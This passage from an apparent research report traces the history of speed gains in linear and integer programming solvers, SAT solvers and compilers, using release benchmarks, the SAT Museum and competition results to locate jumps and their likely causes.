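Bixby attributes the fast years mainly to rivalry between methods. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published the method that led to barrier codes. It drew theorists and programmers back to LP, and the people working on simplex codes found that they could keep up. The yearly rate probably did rise, but no one can tell by how much, because there are no comparable measurements from before CPLEX 1.0.

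The end of the fast years is easier to see. Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard LP algorithms had essentially not improved since 2004. In 2022 he dated the end of this standstill to about 2015 and estimated that simplex codes had since become about three times as fast on large models, or 17% a year. Koch and colleagues measured a ninefold gain between about 2001 and 2020, which fits this reasonably well. If speed tripled after 2015 and did not change from 2004 to 2015, it would have tripled in the three years up to 2004, or 44% a year.

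The solver company Gurobi reports a much larger gain for its own code. Its *Unmatched Performance* says the current LP software is 52 times as fast as version 1.1, which came out soon after the company's first release in 2009. But that figure is based on PAR10 scores on 750 hard models, and part of the gain comes from a change in the default method. Versions 1 to 4 ran only the dual simplex method, while later versions run several methods at once on an eight-core machine and stop when one finishes. The figure is therefore a fair estimate of the speedup for a customer with that machine, but a poor measure of how much any single LP algorithm improved.

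### Integer programming and the jump of 1998

MIP codes had stagnated for longer. By Bixby's account, commercial codes kept the branch-and-bound methods of the 1970s until the late 1990s and got faster only because machines and LP codes did. His test of twelve CPLEX versions starts with version 1.2, released in 1991, the first that could handle integer variables. Version 2.1 was 3.1 times as fast as version 1.2. Version 3.0, in 1994, was nearly 5.5 times as fast as the version before it, as the dual simplex method matured. Version 6.5, in 1998, was more than 10 times as fast as its predecessor. Bixby puts the total speedup over all eleven upgrades at 29,530, so the other eight together gave a factor of about 173, or about 1.9 each on average.

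The number of years of progress that version 6.5 was worth depends on the usual yearly rate, which a few large jumps can inflate. The table shows this number calculated in three ways, using 10 and 5.5 as the sizes of the jumps.

| Releases used for the usual rate | Usual yearly factor | Version 3.0, years at once | Version 6.5, years at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 1.90 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| All but 6.5 | 1.65 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
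| All but 3.0 and 6.5 | 1.48 | 4.3 | 5.9 |

The last row seems the most sensible, since a usual rate should describe ordinary years. At that rate, version 6.5 was worth about six years of progress. CPLEX 5.0 dates from 1997 and version 6.0 came after it, so 6.0 and 6.5 were at most about a year apart. The field therefore ended up about five years ahead of its trend, half of what AI Impacts required for a substantial discontinuity. Chaining inflates Bixby's factors, as the previous section explained, but it inflates both the jump and the usual rate, so the number of years is more reliable than the factors.

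Version 6.5 was most likely a one-time jump rather than the start of faster progress, though Bixby gives exact figures for only a few releases. Between 1991 and 1998, versions 2.1 and 3.0 together gained a factor of 17, and versions 4.0, 5.0 and 6.0 gained an unknown factor x. The five releases after 6.5, up to 2007, must then have gained 173/x. The yearly rates before and after 6.5 are equal if x is about 1.9, and a larger x means that progress was slower after 6.5. Bixby calls every release a significant improvement, with the arguable exception of 6.0, and a factor of 1.4 each from 4.0 and 5.0 would be enough to reach 1.9. If all eight releases without figures gained equally, progress ran at 98% a year before 6.5 and 43% a year after it.

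Comparisons on a fixed set of models show the same pattern. The earlier comparison found that CPLEX 8.0 was 12 times faster than CPLEX 5.0, a gain of 64% a year over the five years that include version 6.5. Koch and colleagues report that Tobias Achterberg and Roland Wunderling extended the study to CPLEX 12.5, released in 2012, and found a mean speedup of 4.71 on 2,928 models. Counted from version 8.0, where the earlier study stopped, that is about 17% a year.

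Gurobi's early releases improved at close to the rates in the table if the time is counted from CPLEX 11.0, released in 2007. Gurobi 1.0 roughly equalled that version in 2009. Bixby, who also co-founded Gurobi, lists speedups by factors of 2.4, 2.2, 1.3, 2.0, 2.2 and 1.4 for the six steps from version 1.0 to version 6.5 in 2015. He gives the total as 38.6, slightly less than the product of these rounded figures. That is 84% a year over the six years from 2009, but 58% a year over the eight years from 2007. The figures are also quite uncertain. Bixby put the gain from Gurobi 1.0 to 5.0 at 16.2 in 2012 and at 12.8 in 2015.

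### Five tools and what followed them

MINOS, from Stanford in 1977, and XMP, which Roy Marsten released in 1979, were among the first widely used LP codes in portable Fortran. Marsten also designed XMP so that other programs could call it to solve LPs. The mainframe codes were closed systems, and Bixby thinks they seriously hindered research on integer programming. He cites Grötschel and Holland, who used MPSX/370 for the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They found the package so badly suited to adding cuts that faster ways of finding cuts were hardly worth programming. The algorithms in commercial LP and MIP codes changed little over the next ten years or so, and progress did not speed up, as far as anyone can tell without release-by-release timings from that period.

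The callable library made the same idea commercial. Researchers could embed CPLEX in their own programs as a black box that solved LPs, and nearly all later solvers copied the design. Its date is unclear. Bixby's 2012 history places it in the first versions of CPLEX, from 1988, but Bixby (2020) says the idea came to him in the mid-1990s. If the earlier date is right, the library arrived at the start of the fastest period in the LP record, along with the first barrier codes, renewed interest in simplex, and CPLEX itself as a new competitor. An embeddable interface doesn't make the simplex method inside it faster, and the improvements Bixby lists, such as dual steepest edge and better linear algebra for sparse problems, are all algorithmic. If the later date is right, the library arrived shortly before the big jump in MIP, which makes it a more plausible cause there.

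LP researchers already had a public test library, NETLIB, when Bixby and two colleagues assembled MIPLIB for integer programs. Accounts of when MIPLIB started differ by a year, because its first edition dates from 1991 and its second from 1992. Koch (2014) lists 61 instances in each of these, 65 in the 1996 edition and 60 in the 2003 edition. The 2010 edition had 361, 87 of them set aside for benchmarking. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch write that it was also the first edition whose contents all the major solver developers agreed on.

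The first edition of MIPLIB came out in the same year as CPLEX's first MIP version, so again there is no earlier rate of progress to compare with. The 1994 jump came from the dual simplex method, which developers could test on any LP. The third edition came out two years before CPLEX 6.5, and neither the 2003 nor the 2010 edition preceded a visible rise in the rate. Achterberg and Wunderling's figure of 17% a year covers the releases of both later editions, as does the record of SIP and its successor SCIP, academic MIP solvers from Berlin. When Koch, Martin and Pfetsch ran ten successive versions of these solvers on one computer and the 87 benchmark instances, no version was more than about a third faster than the one before. The time limit cut the slowest runs short, which would have made a large jump look somewhat smaller.

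MIPLIB did have one measurable effect. When the 2003 edition appeared, nobody had solved 35 of its 60 instances. A year later 21 remained, then 19, 19 and 7 in the following three years, and 4 by 2012. The drop also reflects faster computers and effort aimed at the listed problems, since a first solution is worth a publication and developers use the library to tune their solvers. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch conclude that the counts probably overstate progress. Methods from outside the field can also solve such problems. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra proved that known answers to three open MIPLIB problems are the best possible, taking 11 to 34 minutes on each, according to Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges*.

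The vendors' private libraries of customer models are probably the more important tool for daily work. By 2007 Bixby had collected 2,791 real problems over almost twenty years, though he dropped easy ones and near duplicates before his test. Gurobi's collection held 3,550 MIP models in 2015, and Gurobi now tests on more than 10,000 models of all types. With such a collection, a developer can find out overnight whether an idea helps in general or only on the problem that inspired it. Because the collections grew a few models at a time over decades, a record of releases can't show a break caused by them, but they could well have supported the steady growth between the jumps.

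Hans Mittelmann of Arizona State University has publicly compared solvers for both LP and MIP since about 2003, at first on problems he chose himself and later on libraries such as MIPLIB. If public rankings sped up the algorithms, LP should have gained most from them in the decade after 2004, but it stood still in those years. The rankings did let newcomers prove themselves. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that three Chinese solvers, COPT in 2019, MindOpt in 2020 and OptVerse in 2021, each took first place in the LP benchmark when they first appeared. Their arrival may have pushed the older companies to work on LP again, but Bixby dates the start of the recovery to about four years before COPT.

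### Where the tenfold gain came from

Version 6.5 was the one release that changed what MIP users could do. Bixby attributes this to theory from the previous thirty years or so, when mathematicians had published ways to tighten and shrink integer programs and commercial solvers had used almost none of them. In 1998 the company set out to add as many as it could. Edward Rothberg and Zonghao Gu, who had recently joined, did most of the work, and Bixby also credits them with new ideas of their own. The release combined a stable dual simplex method, about a dozen heuristics for finding good solutions early, better rules for choosing which variable to split on, stronger presolve and a family of cuts.

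Bixby illustrates the change with a small supply-chain scheduling model. CPLEX 5.0 went through 489,870 cases in 3,466 seconds. CPLEX 11.0, from 2007, applied 215 cuts before and during its search and went through 12 cases in 0.63 seconds. The number of cases doesn't depend on the machine, so comparing the two counts shows how much of the gain came from mathematics.

The age of the ideas supports Bixby's account. Ralph Gomory published his mixed-integer cuts in 1960, but for decades most solver developers thought them useless in practice. That changed in the 1990s, when Egon Balas and colleagues returned to them. Bixby and Rothberg later switched off one type of cut at a time to measure how much each contributed. Huang and colleagues report that the solver's performance fell most without Gomory's cuts, the oldest of them.

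A rival explanation is that tools from the previous ten years made it possible to put the published ideas to use. Adding cuts means solving a slightly larger LP again and again, which is only practical when a program can add constraints quickly and restart from its last solution. Academics learned to do this with the embeddable LP codes, and during the 1990s many wrote their own branch-and-bound programs around them. The Berlin group's solver, SIP, is good evidence for this explanation. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch report that SIP, which Alexander Martin began in 1994, roughly matched CPLEX's own MIP solver by 1998. One researcher could get that far because he built on CPLEX's LP code, so the hardest part was already done. A large model library would also help developers choose among dozens of published tricks, since many of them slow a solver down on most problems.

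The history before 1988 is evidence against giving the tools most of the credit. In 1983 Crowder, Johnson and Padberg added cuts and presolve to IBM's closed MPSX/370, and in 1987 Van Roy and Wolsey did the same with another commercial code, SCICONIC. Both teams solved real problems that ordinary branch-and-bound could not, without a callable library or MIPLIB. Bixby writes that the vendors saw the results and did not change their products. In 1991, seven years before version 6.5, MINTO, a research code from Georgia Tech, became the first general MIP solver to use cuts systematically.

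Lack of tools can't explain why companies ignored methods that worked in their own software. Commercial habit and a shortage of people who knew both the theory and the code are better explanations. The tools may still have made the job much easier in 1998 than it would have been in 1987, but we can't tell by how much without a solver that had the theory but not the tools. If so, their effect appeared six to ten years after they arrived. Within a year or two of the callable library or the first MIPLIB, nothing in the MIP code was clearly due to either.

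The size of the jump also depended on the backlog of unused ideas. Thirty years' worth could go into one release, and a similar effort a few years later would have yielded much less. This fits the evidence that version 6.5 brought a one-time jump and that progress was no faster afterwards.

### The latest releases

Progress in MIP has slowed since Gurobi's early years. Gurobi put version 13.0 at 92 times the speed of version 1.1, measured with PAR10 on hard models. If the solver became 38.6 times faster in the first six years, it became only about 2.4 times faster in the ten years after 2015, or 9% a year. This is a rough estimate because the two figures were scored differently, but the gains Gurobi reports for single releases are consistent with it. Those gains were all measured on its private library, so outsiders can't check them. The total speedup also depends on the test. On a newer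 machine and a slightly different set of models, the current figure is 84 rather than 92 for MIP and 52 rather than 44 for LP.

| Gurobi version | Date | MIP, all models | MIP, hard models | LP, all models | LP, hard models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 2022 | 13% | 24% | 10% | 25% |
| 13.0 | November 2025 | 8.2% | 15.9% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| 14.0 | November 2026 | 26% | not given | 23% | not given |

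The figures for version 10.0 come from a Gurobi press release that counts a model as hard if it takes more than 100 seconds to solve. Gurobi's *More Speed, More Ways to Solve* uses the same definition for version 13.0, and its *What's New* gives a single average for each type of problem for 14.0. The LP figures for 10.0 and 14.0 are for running several methods at once.

Version 14.0 is the first Gurobi release since January 2026, the date from which METR looked for an effect of language models on discoveries, and it provides the figure missing from METR's August check. Measured as a ratio of logarithms, MIP progress in the past year was 2.9 times as fast as the year before if the 26% is an average over all MIP models, and 1.6 times as fast if it covers only hard ones. The change in LP is more striking because version 13.0 gained almost nothing and Gurobi (2024) reported gains of only 2% to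 4% for the barrier and dual simplex methods in version 12.0.

Earlier releases also brought large gains, though. Gurobi 9.1 (2020) made the dual simplex method 29% faster overall and 66% faster on hard models, compared with 24% overall in version 14.0. In MIP, each of the six steps up to 2015 gained at least 30%. By the two-in-a-row convention, one strong release doesn't start a new trend, and the company's published results don't show how its developers achieved the gains. Version 13.0 also added a newer LP method that suits graphics processors, and version 14.0 made it faster. Most of the older comparisons leave that method out.

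## SAT solvers since 1992

SAT solvers come from competing groups that now mostly publish their code, so groups often use each other's solvers as tools. The field adopted a common file format in 1993, began holding regular competitions in 2002 and, in 2013, introduced a rule that solvers must give a proof when they answer that a problem has no solution.

### How a SAT solver works

Most exact SAT solvers descend from DPLL, a method that Martin Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland published in 1962. (The P stands for Hilary Putnam, who had worked with Davis on an earlier method.) A DPLL solver gives one variable a value, works out what follows, and backs up when a clause fails. Take this formula, in which all six clauses have to hold:

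1. (A or B)
2. (A or not B or C)
3. (not A or not C or D)
4. (not A or not C or not D)
5. (not A or C or D)
6. (not A or C or not D)

Suppose the solver goes through the variables in alphabetical order and tries true before false. Setting A to true satisfies clauses 1 and 2, and setting B to true changes nothing. If C is true, clause 3 requires D to be true and clause 4 requires it to be false, which is a dead end. The solver goes back to its latest choice and makes C false, but clauses 5 and 6 then conflict over D in the same way. Next it makes B false and reaches the same two dead ends, although B does not affect them. It makes A false only after all four dead ends. Clause 1 now requires B, clause 2 requires C, and D can have either value, so the answer is yes.

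The solver hit four dead ends where two would have been enough. With 20 irrelevant variables between A and C instead of one, it would hit about two million.

Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced with their solver Grasp in 1996, avoids this waste. At the first dead end, the solver works out that clauses 3 and 4 cannot both hold when A and C are true, so it adds the clause (not A or not C) to the formula. It then jumps back over B to A, the most recent earlier choice that contributed to the conflict, and the new clause makes C false. Clauses 5 and 6 then conflict, and the solver learns the clause (not A). It has hit two dead ends, and would still hit only two if there were 20 irrelevant variables between A and C.

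Chaff, a solver from 2001, made the method fast. Solvers spend most of their time looking for clauses that have only one way left to hold, as clause 3 did when it required D. Chaff watches just two parts of each clause and ignores the clause until one of them becomes false. It then looks for another part to watch, and if it finds none, the remaining watched part has to be true. In a clause with 50 parts, most changes therefore require no work. Chaff also needs less computation to choose the next variable, a step developers call branching. Grasp tried to satisfy as many clauses as possible with each choice, which took a lot of counting. Chaff gives every variable an activity score, raises it when the variable appears in a newly learned clause, and lets all scores fade over time. In the example, A and C, but not B, would gain points at the first dead end.

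CDCL solvers also restart every so often. They drop all their choices but keep the learned clauses and the scores, so a bad early choice does less harm. Rsat, which won the 2007 competition, restarted often and saved the last value of each variable, so it lost little work each time.

Modern solvers also simplify the formula, most effectively by eliminating variables. To remove D from the example, a program combines each clause that contains D with each clause that contains "not D". Clauses 3 and 4 give (not A or not C), and clauses 5 and 6 give (not A or C). The other two pairs give clauses that always hold, so two clauses replace four. Removing C in the same way leaves only (A or B) and (not A), which can be solved without any search. On larger formulas, combining clauses can add far more clauses than it removes, so solvers eliminate a variable only when the number of clauses doesn't grow.

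Like Gomory's cuts, the idea was old. The University of Freiburg's *SAT'25 Test-of-Time Award* (2025) traces it to Davis and Putnam's procedure. In 2005, Eén and Biere made it fast enough to be practical, described the method in *Effective Preprocessing in SAT through Variable and Clause Elimination*, and released it as a program called SatELite.

### The SAT Museum

For *The SAT Museum* (2023), Biere, Fleury and colleagues collected winners of the SAT competitions from 1992 to 2022 and other historically important solvers, and ran them all on one cluster. When they began in 2019, many download links were dead, and some solvers' developers had to search their old computers for the code. They wrote nearly 10,000 lines of patches, partly to make the code work with a modern compiler and partly to fix bugs, such as limits that cut off long clauses. The 2015 winner abcdSAT, like BerkMin and Siege,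 survives only as a compiled program. Each solver had 5,000 seconds and 127 gigabytes of memory per instance, on 2.1 GHz Xeon processors.

Biere and colleagues also checked the Time Leap Challenge and found that zChaff and Grasp had reported an unsatisfiable instance as satisfiable. They say that correcting such errors makes the newer solvers look much better than in the published result.

The table shows how many instances some of the solvers finished on two of the museum's benchmark sets, from the competitions of 2011 and 2022.

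| Solver | Main addition | 2011 set (300) | 2022 set (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm1 (1992) | DPLL with careful branching | 19 | 14 |
| Grasp (1997) | clause learning | 35 | 7 |
| Chaff (2001) | watching, activity scores | 103 | 47 |
| BerkMin (2003) | more weight on recent clauses | 125 | 77 |
| MiniSat (2005) | short, clean code | 153 | 135 |
| MiniSat (2008) | built-in preprocessing | 193 | 190 |
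| Lingeling (2014) | simplification during the search | 203 | 205 |
| MapleCOMSPS (2016) | separate modes for "yes" and "no" instances | 217 | 237 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | returning to the best partial assignment | 229 | 266 |
| Kissat-MAB (2021) | steadier branching | 245 | 284 |

The solvers rank in nearly the same order on both sets, but the progress came at different times. The next table gives the average yearly gain, in percentage points of each set, between Grasp, Chaff, MiniSat 2008, MapleCOMSPS and Kissat-MAB. It adds the 2020 set and 5,355 instances from the competition's anniversary track, for which *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2024) gives results.

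| Benchmark set | 1997–2001 | 2001–2008 | 2008–2016 | 2016–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 2020 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| 2022 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Anniversary | 4.3 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Progress was fastest before 2001 on the 2011 set, between 2001 and 2008 on the 2022 set, and after 2016 on the 2020 set. The results differ partly because of how organisers choose instances. According to *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021), the organisers threw out every newly submitted instance that MiniSat could solve in under ten minutes. Solvers from MiniSat's time were therefore bound to do badly on most of the 2020 set, which left more room for later solvers to improve. The 2011 set has less room for improvement, since Kissat-MAB already solves 82% of it.

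On all four sets, progress slowed after 2008 and picked up a little after 2016. The pickup is evidence that the slowdown was not just due to running out of unsolved instances, since that problem gets worse with time. But on the anniversary set, by far the largest, the rate rose only from 1.3 to 1.4 points a year.

According to Biere and colleagues, SAT solvers improved slowly in most years, with a jump every three to five years. They date one big jump to about 2006, when preprocessing arrived, and a less consistent one to 2016 or 2019, depending on the benchmark set. They attribute the later jump to changes in the search and more aggressive variable elimination.

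Even a large improvement can disappear on other instances. The 2023 winner, SBVA-CaDiCaL, solved 285 instances on the 2023 set, while the 2022 winner solved 232. On the 2022 set, SBVA-CaDiCaL solved 272 and the 2022 winner 281. On the anniversary set, they solved 3,906 and 3,930. The 2023 set contained many hard combinatorial puzzles that suited SBVA-CaDiCaL's new technique. Since 2017, every team in the main track has had to submit 20 instances of its own, and Biere and colleagues ask whether too many teams had chosen the same kind of instance.

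### The file format and the competitions

The DIMACS format is named after a research centre at Rutgers University that ran a programming challenge in the early 1990s. It is a plain text file with one number per variable and a minus sign for "not". The clause (not A or C) becomes the line "-1 3 0", where the 0 marks the end. Any solver that reads the format can run on any published instance that uses it. Without the format, the museum could not have run 30 years of solvers on the same files. Boehm1 predates it, so the team had to change how that program read its input.

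Progress did not visibly speed up after 1993. On the anniversary set, Boehm1 solved 831 instances, Posit from 1995 solved 865, and Grasp, which used clause learning, solved 795. Clause learning is probably the most important idea in the field, but it did not help on typical competition instances until Chaff made it fast. It did help enormously on chosen problems. Grace reproduces a comparison by Marques-Silva on nine problems, one of which took Posit 311 seconds and Grasp 0.02. That is a speedup of about 15,000 times if both ran on the same machine, which is unclear. The field's biggest step would therefore date to 1996 if judged by that problem, but to Chaff if judged by the anniversary set.

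SAT competitions took place in 1992, 1993 and 1996, and regularly from 2002. Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025), in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, count 17 competitions, 5 smaller "SAT Races" and one "SAT Challenge" since 2002. Many people in the field consider the competitions a main cause of its progress. Comparing 1997–2001 with 2001–2008 does not show whether they are right, because the yearly gain rose on the 2020 and 2022 sets and fell on the other two. The years just before the regular competitions were also unusually good, because Chaff came out in 2001.

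The competitions made solvers easier to reuse. Early contestants did not have to publish their source code or even a finished program. By 2020, entrants to the main track had to publish their code, describe their methods and submit new problem instances, all of which the next year's teams could use.

### MiniSat or preprocessing

MiniSat is the clearest example of a solver that became a tool. Niklas Eén and Niklas Sörensson published it in 2003 as a small, clean, reusable CDCL solver without the features its rivals had accumulated. In 2005, MiniSat combined with the SatELite preprocessor won the competition by a wide margin.

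The organisers of the 2006 SAT Race also ran older solvers on that year's 100 instances, so their results separate the effect of good code from that of preprocessing. SAT-Race's *Results* (2006) list 43 instances solved by BerkMin, 58 by Siege, 66 by MiniSat alone and 73 by MiniSat with the preprocessor SatELite. Good code alone thus gained 8 instances over Siege, the best of the older solvers in this group, and preprocessing added 7 more.

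Preprocessing adds even less in the museum's data. Over the eight competition sets from 2002 to 2023, the 2005 version of MiniSat solved 984 instances alone and 979 with the SatELite preprocessor. Adding SatELite let it solve 13 more instances on the 2022 set but 23 fewer on the 2021 set. The 2008 version of MiniSat solved 1,275 of the same instances, but by then it had built-in preprocessing, and frequent restarts had become standard. The jump that Biere and colleagues date to the arrival of preprocessing probably had several causes.

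MiniSat's lead over Siege is also smaller than it appears in the first table. On the 2022 set, MiniSat solved 135 instances and Siege 56, but Siege stopped early without an answer on 102 others. In the 2006 race, which used instances closer to those the old programs were written for, MiniSat solved 66 and Siege 58.

MiniSat's influence on later solvers is much easier to see. At least eleven of the 15 winners from 2005 to 2019 contained its code, going by the histories in Biere and colleagues and Froleyks and colleagues. These were the SatELite combination, MiniSat itself in 2006 and 2008, CryptoMiniSat in 2010, Glucose in 2011 and 2012, abcdSAT in 2015 (which used Glucose for its search), and four Maple-family solvers from 2016 to 2019. The others were Rsat and three entries by Armin Biere, who wrote his own code.

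Different people wrote the Maple winners, and each new version added an idea or two to the last. Glucose was likewise built on MiniSat, with a new way of choosing which learned clauses to keep. From 2009 the organisers ran a separate contest for small changes to MiniSat, and later to Glucose, because several advances had needed only a few new lines of code. The 2020 rules capped these "hacks" at about 1,000 characters.

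The yearly gain fell on all four sets between 2008 and 2016, when five of the eight winners contained MiniSat's code. A tool like MiniSat should speed up research, since a newcomer with one good idea no longer has to write a solver first, and the gain might have fallen further without it. But shared code may also have kept many teams working on similar ideas. In 2020 the four best solvers came from four separate code bases, which Froleyks and colleagues say had not happened for many years, and the differences between the top solvers were larger than in other recent competitions.

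Kissat and CaDiCaL, both by Biere and his colleagues, have since replaced MiniSat. Every main-track winner from 2020 to 2026 contains code from one or the other. The University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals* (2024) reports that a new version of Kissat won all three main-track categories that year, and that the runners-up were descendants of older versions. Biere received an award for this at the 2026 competition, according to the University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* (2026).

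### Proofs of "no" answers

A "yes" answer is easy to check, because the solver prints its assignment and anyone can test it against the clauses. A "no" answer used to be taken on trust. Since 2013, solvers in the competition have had to write out the clauses they learn, such as (not A or not C) in the example, until two of them contradict each other. A separate program then checks that each step of this proof is sound. In 2020 the organisers moved four solvers out of the main track because their proofs were invalid.

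This rule could slow progress on "no" instances, since some techniques are hard to turn into proofs. Progress on "no" instances in the anniversary set did slow after 2014, but the rule may have contributed little, because new techniques mostly targeted "yes" instances and Lingeling was already unusually strong on "no" instances. From MiniSat 2008 to Lingeling 2014, the number of solved "no" instances rose from 1,510 to 1,932, while solved "yes" instances rose only from 1,517 to 1,538. From Lingeling to Kissat-MAB, solved "no" instances rose by 89 and solved "yes" instances by 394. Proofs also help developers by catching bugs that would otherwise spread with shared code.

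### Was there a breakthrough after 2003?

Biere and colleagues built the museum to answer a claim that there had been no "major performance breakthrough" in close to two decades. They attribute the claim to the two researchers who introduced clause learning, Marques-Silva in a 2019 talk and Sakallah at a 2023 seminar.

By the museum's counts, solvers have clearly improved. On the 2022 set, Kissat-MAB solved more than twice as many instances as the 2005 version of MiniSat and almost four times as many as BerkMin. The museum's paper acknowledges two weaknesses: everyone who wrote it has a stake in the competition, and developers tune new solvers on old competition instances. The tuning is less of a concern because solvers also improved on the 2020 set, most of which was new that year. The winners of 2016 to 2019 solved 179, 181, 191 and 206 of its instances, respectively.

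Counts of solved instances do not fully answer the sceptics, though. All the winners since 2002 are CDCL solvers, and the later gains came from better branching, restarts, simplification and data structures. If a breakthrough means a new method as important as clause learning, Marques-Silva and Sakallah have a good case. Progress is also hard to find in some uses of SAT solvers. Biere and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, which looked at programs that call a solver many times on slightly changed formulas. In that setting, the competition winners of 2016 to 2020 did no better than MiniSat, except on two families of problems. But on another task of this kind, finding variables that have the same value in every solution, CaDiCaL beats MiniSat by a wide margin.

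Grace's figures suggest that progress sped up after 2009. She compared the best times achieved in consecutive competitions on the industrial and handcrafted instances that appeared in both. These times fell by 13% a year from 2007 to 2009 and by 36% a year from 2009 to 2011, which is about three times as fast on a log scale. Progress also sped up on random instances, which change every year, so tuning to known problems can't be the whole explanation.

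There are good reasons not to call this a break. The organisers changed computers for 2011. The new processors had a lower clock speed but four times the cache, and the machines had 16 times the memory. The second period also has only 51 repeated instances, compared with 138 in the first, and more of them were hard ones, which tend to improve more. The museum removes the hardware difference, and its data show progress slowing. On the anniversary set, the winners of 2007, 2009 and 2011 solved 2,568, 3,004 and 3,214 instances, so the gain fell by about half in the second period. The two methods differ, since Grace measured the best entrant's time on each instance, but a threefold acceleration should have been at least partly visible in both.

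### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The 2025 main track had 400 instances. Codel and colleagues list AE-Kissat-MAB as the winner with 327 solved, ahead of Kissat with 321 and Kissat-VSA with 317. The winner's lead came from "yes" instances, of which it solved 173 and Kissat solved 163. An entry combining Kissat with a tool called Satsuma did not place.

Satsuma looks for symmetry in formulas. Suppose a formula encodes the question of whether ten identical machines can finish a set of jobs in a day. Any plan remains valid if two machines swap all their jobs, so there can be up to 3.6 million copies of the same plan that differ only in how the machines are numbered. A solver that has ruled out one copy may waste time ruling out the others. Symmetry-breaking tools such as Satsuma add clauses that exclude copies, for example by requiring the first job to run on machine 1.

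The added clauses can slow a solver down. Anders, Brenner and Rattan (2026) found in *Satsuma* that their tool sped up Kissat on competition instances and ran faster than an older tool, BreakID. *Orbitopal Fixing in SAT* (Anders, Codel and Heule, 2026) then adapted a technique from MIP solvers. The latest version, described in *Simplify, Order, Break, Repeat* (Anders, Codel and Heule, 2026), adds only clauses with one or two literals. These simplify the formula, which can reveal more symmetries, so the tool repeats the process. The proofs also stay short, which matters under the competition's rules.

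With this approach, the combination of Satsuma and Kissat won the main track in July 2026. According to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report from a research group in Karlsruhe, it solved 276 instances within 5,000 seconds each. The 2025 winner solved 327, but the instances and computers were different, so comparing the two numbers doesn't measure progress. The group's own parallel solver, Mallob, also used Satsuma and solved 300 instances within 1,000 seconds each on 32 cores.

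Tests on fixed sets are more useful for judging the size of the step. The competition's PAR-2 score counts a timeout as twice the time limit. Anders and colleagues report that Satsuma cut CaDiCaL's score by 22% on the 2025 set and by 12% on the anniversary set. In the museum's timings, the best solvers' PAR-2 scores on the anniversary set fell by about 4% a year between 2016 and 2021, so a 12% cut equals about three years of progress. This estimate is rough because the computers were different and the current CaDiCaL is not the solver that won.

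## Compilers and shared numerical libraries

Every solver release is compiled, and most call numerical routines that other people wrote. A sudden gain in a solver's measured performance could therefore come from the compiler or those routines, and several tests show how large such a gain could be.

### Proebsting's law

In 1998 the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting proposed a pessimistic counterpart to Moore's law, the observation that chip capacity doubles every 18 to 24 months. Proebsting's law is that better compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years. A compiler can translate a program literally, or it can optimise it, for example by moving a calculation out of a loop when its result never changes. If optimised programs run about four times as fast as literal translations, and researchers had worked on optimisation for about 36 years, then speed doubled twice in that time,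 or once every 18 years. Scott (2001) notes in *On Proebsting's Law* that the 4 and the 36 are round assumptions, picked to give 18.

Scott measured the ratio on a 600 MHz Alpha workstation with SPEC95, a standard collection of test programs. It averaged 3.3 for everyday programs, such as a compiler and a file compressor, and 8.1 for scientific programs. Spread over the years since 1955, when research on optimising compilers began, these ratios amount to gains of a little under 3% a year for the first group and about 5% for the second, compared with the 4% implied by Proebsting's law.

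The ratios probably understate progress, because even with optimisation switched off, Scott's compiler used techniques that the earliest compilers lacked. They also can't show whether the rate of progress changed, since each is a single number that Scott had to spread evenly over 45 years.

A more direct test is to compile the same code with an old and a new compiler. A blog post that shares Scott's title, *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), did this by compiling an 8,500-line library for processing 3D models with versions of the LLVM compiler from 2010 and 2020. The newer compiler's code mostly ran 10% to 20% faster, though a few routines gained much more and a few ran up to 5% slower. The newer compiler also took about 2.2 times as long to compile with optimisation. The post suggests, half-jokingly, that compilers double the speed of code every 50 years. The library was already carefully tuned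 by hand, which left the compiler less to improve, so ordinary code may have gained more.

A single release can exceed that rate. Christina (2025) reports in *GCC 15* that one release of the GCC compiler brought gains of 3% to 5% on a newer SPEC collection on Arm processors. Some of that came from tuning the compiler for recent Arm chips.

One routine in CPLEX provides a natural experiment on the effect of compilers. It is a special simplex routine for network-flow problems, such as sending goods through a network at the lowest cost. On 16 of these problems, Koch and colleagues found that version 7.0 from 2000 and version 12.10 from 2019 took exactly the same number of steps, so the routine had probably not changed. The two versions also ran equally fast on the same computer, although Proebsting's law predicts that the newer one would be about twice as fast. The routine is hard for a compiler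 to speed up because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Barrier codes do far more arithmetic, but their developers often write the critical parts in assembly language, which leaves the compiler little to improve.

These gains are small compared with the solvers' own progress. Koch and colleagues measured progress of 12% a year for LP. At that rate, a 5% gain from a new compiler equals about five months of progress, which is too little to distinguish from chance variation in solver timings.

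### What a speed test misses

Proebsting concluded that language researchers should work less on optimisation and more on making programmers productive. Scott also quotes a reply from Bill Pugh, another compiler researcher, who argued that the two goals overlap because a good optimiser lets people write in a convenient style without making their programs slower.

The assembler codes used for linear programming (LP) in the mid-1980s had to be rewritten to run on another type of machine. Bixby wrote CPLEX in C, so the same source code could run on a Cray, a Hewlett-Packard workstation and later a Pentium. Comparisons of running times don't include the years of rewriting that compilers saved.

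A newer example is cuPDLP, a program that solves LPs on graphics processors. It was written in Julia, a high-level language that suits quick experiments. Lu, Peng and Yang (2025) wrote its successor, *cuPDLPx*, in both Julia and C. The C version was only about 20% faster, while their changes to the algorithm made the solver two to five times as fast. They could therefore try out ideas in Julia with little loss of speed. Routines from NVIDIA, the chip maker, do most of the computation in both versions, so the Julia version's speed is due as much to NVIDIA's library as to the Julia compiler.

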